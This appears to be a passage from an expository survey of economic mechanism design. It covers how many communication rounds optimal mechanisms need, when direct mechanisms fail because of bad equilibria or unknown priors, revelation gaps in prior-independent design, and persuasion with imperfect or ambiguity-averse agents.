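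The adviser could still reveal information gradually, making some kinds of weather likelier without naming one, and most of the proof deals with this possibility. While category i is still open, a farmer who follows her plan has an expected payoff equal only to the probability of the last weather, the only one in which growing organically pays. He could instead settle in category i and plant the conventional crop for the likeliest weather after i. To keep him on the plan, she has to keep every later weather about as unlikely as the last one. Gan, Ghosh and Teh show that some path at each level of the mechanism therefore leaves nearly all the later weathers possible, so the number of rounds in any optimal mechanism must grow at least in proportion to n.

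The number of rounds needed grows at most linearly with the number of types. A partial question is useful only if it rules out a type that was still possible, and signals with no question between them can be merged into one.

### How much the extra rounds are worth

The example is extreme. In the proof, the loss from an unsuitable organic crop is on the order of 2·n^(3ⁿ), where n is the number of kinds of weather. With only three kinds, the loss is about 15 trillion, while a good harvest is worth 1.

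The theorem also concerns the exact best payoff, and in this example the adviser can get close to it in far fewer rounds. If there are 100 kinds of weather, she can first announce which block of ten contains the actual one, such as 11 to 20, and then run the chain inside that block. Her first question is whether the farmer is in any of categories 0 to 10, and each later question adds one category. After nine partial questions, he has grown the organic crop in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, he grows the conventional crop and gets 1, so his expected payoff is again 1/10, the same as from guessing. She therefore earns at least 0.9 with nine partial questions, even if there are a thousand kinds of weather. With k partial questions, she can secure k/(k + 1). The theorem doesn't settle whether a few rounds are nearly enough in every problem with a credible agent.

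Gan, Ghosh and Teh leave open how hard it is to find the best mechanism with partial questions. The linear program for four stages doesn't extend to this problem, because the tree of possible questions and answers may grow exponentially with its depth. Even with a single question, there are more than 500 million ways to divide thirty types into two groups, and any of these divisions might be the best one to ask about.

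### Long conversations without obligations

Rounds can also multiply when nobody is bound by what he says, if the parties have to talk to each other directly. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) gives an example with a seller who names a price after talking to a buyer. The item is worth 3, 6 or 12 to him, with equal probability, and it costs her 2 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise. They ought always to trade, since even the lowest value exceeds the highest cost. If they don't talk, she charges 6 when her cost is 0 and 12 when it is 2, and some buyers go without. Their joint gain depends on how many rounds they talk for:

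| Rounds of communication | Joint gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.47 |
| 1 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 6.53 |
| 3 | 6.6, the most possible |

*On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2014) studies a similar problem in auctions. A bidder takes part in auctions on two successive days, and on the first day he knows which of two distributions his value for the second day's auction will come from. If the auctioneer and the bidder have no contract, the best mechanism may need several rounds of communication on the first day alone.

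*Bayesian Conversations* (2023) studies two people who each have one of two types and exchange information before one of them chooses between two actions. Either they reach the best joint payoff a conversation can achieve within six rounds, or no finite number of rounds is enough and the shortfall shrinks by a roughly constant factor as rounds are added. Both cases occur, and a polynomial-time algorithm can determine which one applies. A mediator who collects the information can sometimes achieve a strictly higher joint payoff than any conversation.

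## Unfavourable equilibria, unknown priors and imperfect responses, 1985 to 2026

The simulation argument shows that honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but not that it is the only one. If the agents settle on a different equilibrium, the principal may get much less, even if the original mechanism had no bad equilibria. The direct mechanism omits messages that nobody sends in the original equilibrium, and one of those messages may have prevented the bad equilibrium.

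Rafael Repullo studied the problem of unfavourable equilibria in 1985, as did Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava in 1989. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, cites an example by Palfrey and Srivastava in which a mechanism produces the desired outcome in every equilibrium, but every equivalent direct mechanism also has equilibria with other outcomes. Whitmeyer then asks how a principal must treat bad equilibria for direct mechanisms never to leave her worse off than other mechanisms.

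### Two inspectors who both lie

Whitmeyer's main example has two agents, whom we can picture as inspectors. Each checks a different machine, and each machine is independently sound or faulty with equal probability. The principal asks both inspectors for their findings and records what they say. She gets 1 if both records are right, 0 if both are wrong and −1/2 if only one is right. Each inspector gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and loses 1 if only one lies.

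Honesty is an equilibrium, and so is lying, since neither inspector wants to be the odd one out. In any other equilibrium, each lies half the time on average, and the principal expects

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (−1/2) = 0.

So she gets 1 in the equilibrium where both inspectors are honest and 0 in every other equilibrium. The inspectors get 0 whether both are honest or both lie, so they have no reason to prefer the honest equilibrium.

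Now suppose she lets an inspector pass, which leaves his record blank and gives her 0. The inspectors' preferences over blank records are such that each has these payoffs:

| What he does | The other is honest | The other lies | The other passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Passes | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Passing is better than lying whatever the other inspector does, so neither inspector lies. Once both know this, honesty is better than passing. The only equilibrium is for both to be honest, and the principal gets 1 for certain. This result requires the option to pass, even though neither inspector uses it.

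No direct mechanism can do the same. To get 1, the principal needs both records to be right for all four combinations of machines. Each inspector has only two possible reports and needs both to distinguish a sound machine from a faulty one, so neither can also mean "pass". The only direct mechanism that can give her 1 is therefore the one she started with, apart from swapping labels, and the inspectors may both lie under it. Direct mechanisms that give her nearly 1 have nearly the same bad equilibria, because each inspector strictly prefers to lie when the other does, even after a small change in the rules.

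### A principle of optimism

How much this matters to the principal depends on how she values a mechanism with several equilibria. If she values it by its worst equilibrium, the direct mechanism is worth 0 to her and the one with the extra message is worth 1. If she puts 99% of the weight on the best equilibrium and 1% on the worst, the values are 0.99 and 1, so she still prefers the mechanism with the extra message.

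Suppose the principal values each mechanism by a rule that gives a value between its worst and best equilibrium payoffs and changes continuously with the set of payoffs. Whitmeyer proves that direct mechanisms are sufficient in every environment if and only if this rule values each mechanism at its best equilibrium. The "if" part is the classical revelation principle, and the "only if" part is new.

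The proof for a general rule uses a larger version of the inspectors example. Whitmeyer arranges the agents' types in a circle, and each agent wants to shift his report by the same number of places as the other. Every common shift is an equilibrium, and Whitmeyer can assign any payoff to it. So if a rule values some set of payoffs below the highest payoff in the set, there is an environment in which the best direct mechanism has roughly that set of equilibrium payoffs. Adding one message for each agent removes all but the highest.

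In the inspectors' example, each agent's payoff depends on the other's type, but a modified construction gives the same result when it doesn't. However, the theorem concerns all environments at once, so a cautious principal may still lose nothing by using a direct mechanism in her particular problem, although she can't assume this.

### What remains with a single agent

Both inspectors lie only because each expects the other to lie, which can't happen with one agent. Suppose that in the direct mechanism, type t is just as happy to report t′ as to tell the truth. Reporting t′ gets him the outcome t′ got in the original mechanism, so he was equally willing to send t′'s message there. Every equilibrium of the direct mechanism therefore has the same outcomes as some equilibrium of the original. The principal loses nothing by using the direct mechanism, whether she judges a mechanism by its best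 equilibrium, its worst or a fixed weighted average of the two.

She still has to assume that ties will be broken in her favour. The seller in the first example charged 3 for an item that was worth exactly 3 to the buyer, and assumed that he would buy. A pessimist would charge 2.99 and expect 1.495 instead of 1.5. But she would have the same problem with any other mechanism, so it gives her no reason to prefer an indirect one.

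### When the agents know the prior and the principal doesn't

Whitmeyer's second result drops the assumption that the principal knows how likely each type is. She knows only a set of possible priors and must choose one mechanism for all of them, while the agents know the true prior.

Suppose a head office must choose an easy or a hard course for a trainee. The trainee knows whether he is a beginner or advanced, but he wants the easy course in either case. Head office and the local manager each get a payoff of 1 if the course suits him and 0 otherwise. In some regions 80% of trainees are beginners, and in others 20% are. The manager knows which kind of region this is, but head office doesn't.

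If head office lets the manager choose, he picks the easy course in regions where most trainees are beginners and the hard course in other regions. In both kinds of region, the course suits the trainee 80% of the time.

In a direct mechanism, agents report only their types. The trainee's report is useless, because he will say whatever gets him the easy course. The manager has no type to report, because his preferences are known. Head office can therefore only choose the easy course with some fixed probability q, which gives it 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) in one kind of region and 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) in the other. If it cares about the worse of these two payoffs, its best choice is q = 1/2, which gives it 0.5. It gets 0.8 only if it values each mechanism under the most favourable prior, because it can then choose one course and assume that the region suits it.

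Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle again requires the principal to be completely optimistic, now about both the equilibrium and the prior. Even then, it holds only if each agent with more than one type has the same beliefs about the others under every possible prior. Otherwise, the same type may want to be honest under one prior and lie under another, and the mechanisms that keep agents honest under every prior may all fall short of the best outcome. If at least two agents have two or more types, this condition holds only when the principal knows the prior.

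The failure depends on what counts as a type. Head office could ask the manager what kind of region he works in, and he would tell the truth. Whitmeyer shows that if agents report the prior along with their types, the principal again needs to be optimistic only about which equilibrium is played. Competing principals faced a similar problem, because an agent's ordinary type did not include what he knew about the market.

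### Removing bad equilibria with money

A principal who can use payments freely doesn't need to be optimistic about which equilibrium the agents will play, because she can use the payments to get rid of the bad ones. Suppose two colleagues, Al and Ben, will each get a laptop. Each is equally likely to prefer a large or a small one, and only he knows which. He gains 1 if he gets the size he prefers and 2 if they both get the same size, since they can then share accessories. The principal wants each to have the size he prefers, so she gives each what he asks for.

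If Ben is honest, he is equally likely to ask for either size. Al's request then doesn't affect his chance of matching Ben, so he does best by being honest too. But if Ben always asks for a large laptop, Al will do the same. Even if Al prefers a small one, he gets 2 by matching Ben and only 1 by telling the truth. It is therefore a second equilibrium for both to always ask for large laptops.

The principal can remove it with a side bet. Ben pays Al 2 if their requests match, and Al pays Ben 2 if they differ. When both are honest, each is equally likely to win or lose the bet, whatever size he asks for, so honesty is still an equilibrium and the bet costs neither of them anything on average. But Ben now prefers not to match Al, so if Al asks for a large laptop more than half the time, Ben won't. Al is keener than before to match Ben, so he asks for a large laptop more than half the time only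 if Ben does. The same is true of small laptops, so each must ask for each size exactly half the time, and honesty is then strictly best for both.

Whitmeyer uses bets of this kind to prove that, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest and gives the principal almost the same payoff. The payoff may differ slightly because the original mechanism may leave some types indifferent about lying. The principal first has to make honesty strictly better for them by running a slightly different mechanism with a small probability.

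The proof assumes that types are finite in number and independent, that the principal knows the prior, and that money enters everyone's payoff additively. Each agent must also care only about the outcome and his own type, and any two of his types must differ in how they compare at least some outcomes.

The restriction to an agent's own type is essential. Al cares only about how often Ben asks for each size, which the bet controls, and not about whether Ben is honest. But each inspector cares whether the other is honest. When both lie, "sound" and "faulty" still come up half the time each, so no payment based on their reports could discourage lying without also discouraging honesty.

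The stakes may also have to be large. The agents take part because the bets are fair on average, but an agent may still lose heavily. If the principal is wrong about the prior, the bets aren't fair.

### Measuring the loss

Computer scientists have measured how much a principal who doesn't know the prior loses by using only honest mechanisms. In prior-independent design, she chooses one mechanism for a whole class of priors. The mechanism's guarantee is the smallest fraction, across those priors, of the highest payoff she could have obtained had she known the prior. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, defined the revelation gap as the ratio between the best guarantee from honest mechanisms and the best from all mechanisms.

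Feng, Hartline and Li (2021) found such a gap in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, for a seller who wants to maximise revenue from one buyer. The buyer knows the distribution his value is drawn from. The seller has only a single sample from it, such as what an earlier customer was willing to pay, and the buyer doesn't see this sample. In their "sample-bid" mechanism, the buyer bids b and gets the item if b is higher than the sample s. Whether or not he gets it, he pays α times the smaller of b and s, where the seller fixes α in advance.

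We can see why this helps if values follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that a value exceeds x with probability e^(−x/m). A seller who knew m would charge exactly m and earn m/e, or about 0.37m. Now suppose she doesn't know m and uses the sample-bid mechanism with α = 1. A buyer with value v who bids b expects a payoff of

(v − m)(1 − e^(−b/m)).

If v is above m, he bids as high as he can, always wins, and pays m on average. If v is below m, he bids nothing. The seller therefore earns 0.37m, the same as if she had known m, because the buyer compares his value with m for her.

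If she instead asks him for his value, she has to calculate a price from the sample. A price of c times the sample earns her m × c/(1 + c)² on average, which is at most m/4, so she loses about a third of the revenue. She can't use the simulation argument to avoid this loss, because she would have to know m to bid for him.

The gap varies widely from one problem to another:

| Problem | Honest mechanisms guarantee | Other mechanisms guarantee | Share of the guarantee lost |
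|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, bidders with limited budgets | 37% to 98.7% | 100% | 1.3% to 63% |
| Revenue, one sample, regular values | At most 51.1% | At least 54.5% | At least 6% |
| Revenue, one sample, monotone hazard rate | At most 64.8% | At least 77.2% | At least 16% |
| Gains from trade, one buyer and one seller | No fixed share | At least 50% | 100% |

The first row comes from Feng and Hartline. The next two come from Feng and colleagues, who assume that an honest seller's price rises in proportion to the sample. "Regular" and "monotone hazard rate" are standard restrictions on how values are distributed. Monotone hazard rate is stricter and rules out distributions with many very high values.

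In 2021, Feng and colleagues noted that both gaps known at the time were limited in size, and they asked for a standard problem in which the gap had no limit. Hartline (2026) gives one in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, shown in the last row of the table. A coin toss picks either the buyer or the seller to name a take-it-or-leave-it price, and this simple procedure always achieves at least half of what the best mechanism for a known prior achieves. Whoever names the price knows how the other's values are distributed and can choose it accordingly. An honest mechanism that has to work for every prior can do little more than fix a price in advance, and that price may be far too high or far too low.

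These advantages come from knowledge that the agents have and the principal lacks. An honest prior-independent mechanism works even if nobody knows the prior, but the others generally need agents who know it. With several agents, the principal can also ask each agent about the others, and complicated mechanisms that do this can get arbitrarily close to 100%. Feng and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than about 93% when there is one buyer and one sample.

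### Persuading a judge who knows more about the cases

A persuader who doesn't know the prior may need more signals than the agent has actions. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, although the judge does. The prosecutor knows only how often the judge has convicted in the past. She wants an investigation that guarantees as many convictions as possible, whatever the true share is.

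If defendants are either guilty or innocent, the prosecutor needs only two results, "convict" and "acquit". Suppose the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and 40% of past cases ended in conviction. The guilty share could then be anything from 20% to 70%. The prosecutor plans for 20% and recommends convicting every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. This gives her a 40% conviction rate in the worst case, and a higher rate if more defendants are guilty.

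With three kinds of defendant, two results are no longer enough. Suppose a conviction lowers the judge's payoff by 1 if the defendant is innocent and raises it by 1 if the defendant is guilty. In borderline cases, a conviction doesn't affect his payoff, and he does what the prosecutor prefers. If half of past cases ended in conviction, half of defendants could be innocent and half borderline, or three quarters could be innocent and a quarter guilty, among many other combinations.

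With only two results, the prosecutor can't guarantee more than 1/4:

- If innocent defendants sometimes get one result and sometimes the other, suppose that half of defendants are innocent and half borderline. Both results then include some innocent defendants and no guilty ones, so the judge never convicts.
- If innocent defendants always get the same result, suppose that three quarters are innocent and a quarter guilty. The judge acquits everyone who gets that result, so he convicts at most the guilty quarter.

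Rosenthal's better investigation has three results. Borderline defendants always get "borderline". Guilty ones get "strong", as does one innocent defendant in six, and the other innocent defendants get "weak". The judge always convicts after "borderline". He also convicts after "strong" if there is at least one guilty defendant for every six innocent ones, and his conviction rate is then at least 3/8. If there are fewer guilty defendants than that, he convicts only the borderline ones, but the past conviction rate then implies that they make up more than 3/10 of the total. The prosecutor is therefore sure of 3/10. (She can do better still by giving "strong" to only one innocent defendant in eight, which guarantees her 11/32, or about 0.34.)

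The prosecutor can't use the usual merging argument here, because "borderline" and "strong" lead to the same action under some priors and different actions under others. If nobody is guilty, merging the two would mix borderline defendants with innocent ones, and the judge would acquit them all.

### An agent who doesn't always choose the best action

The same merging argument can fail if the agent is careless. In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, Yang and Zhang (2024) let him take any action whose payoff to him is less than a fixed tolerance below his best. The principal plans for whichever of these actions is worst for her.

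In a version of their example, a driver must turn left or right. Each road is the only open one with probability 0.495, and both are closed with probability 0.01. The principal and the driver each get 1 if he takes an open road and 0 otherwise. His tolerance is 1, so he can be relied on to choose correctly only if a wrong turn would lower his expected payoff by 1, which requires him to be certain which road is open.

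With three messages, the principal can tell the driver exactly what has happened, and he takes an open road 99% of the time. If she can only recommend "left" or "right", she must also use one of these messages when both roads are closed. Suppose she uses "left". A driver who hears it can't be quite certain that the left road is open, so he may turn right. The principal can then rely only on "right", which gives her 0.495. No other way of using two messages guarantees her more.

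Direct recommendations therefore lose half of the best payoff. Yang and Zhang write that such schemes achieve no worthwhile fraction of it, but they prove only a loss of one half. The example also requires an extremely careless driver. After hearing "left", he is 98% sure that the left road is open, so a driver with a tolerance of 0.9 would still obey.

The principal can still merge signals that share both a best action and a set of actions that the agent might take instead. Yang and Zhang prove that she needs at most one signal for each such combination. With n actions, there are n × 2^(n−1) combinations, which is 4 for the driver but 5,120 for an agent with ten actions. They also show that finding an exactly optimal scheme is NP-hard in general, though a computer can find one efficiently if there are few actions or few states.

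### Deliberately vague signals

The agents discussed so far could assign a probability to anything they were unsure of. In *Mechanism design with ambiguous communication devices* (2014), Subir Bose and Ludovic Renou studied principals who deliberately prevent this. People who are averse to ambiguity dislike not knowing the odds, and are commonly modelled as judging each option by the least favourable odds they consider possible. A principal can use this aversion to achieve outcomes that would otherwise not be incentive compatible.

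For example, suppose an employer wants to give unskilled workers a desk job and skilled workers a place on a project. The project is easy or hard with equal probability, and only she knows which. An unskilled worker gets 1 from the desk job. On the project, he gets 3 if it is easy and 0 if it is hard, an average of 1.5, so he claims to be skilled. A skilled worker gets 2 from the project in either case and 1 from the desk job, so he is always honest.

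Before asking, the employer shows the worker a blue or green card. She uses one of two codes. In the first, blue means the project is easy with probability 0.9, and green means it is hard with probability 0.9. In the second, the colours are reversed. She does not tell him which code she is using or how she chose it. Whichever card he sees, the probability that the project is easy may be only 0.1. If he judges his options by the worse code, a false claim is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to him, and he takes the desk job.

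This seems to contradict the earlier result that a signal sent before the question can't help when reports are free. The proof of that result summed the agent's constraints over the signals, using the same probabilities throughout. The unskilled worker fears the first code when he sees green and the second when he sees blue, so his constraints can't be summed this way.

If the worker planned his answer before seeing the card, he would decide to lie, because lying regardless of its colour is worth 1.5 under either code. He changes his mind only once he sees the card. According to *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024), nearly all earlier work on ambiguity in mechanism and information design relied on this kind of inconsistency over time. That paper instead assumes that the agent carries out his original plan, and examines when a persuader can still gain from ambiguity. The employer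 in this example could not, because a worker who kept to his plan would ignore the card and claim to be skilled.
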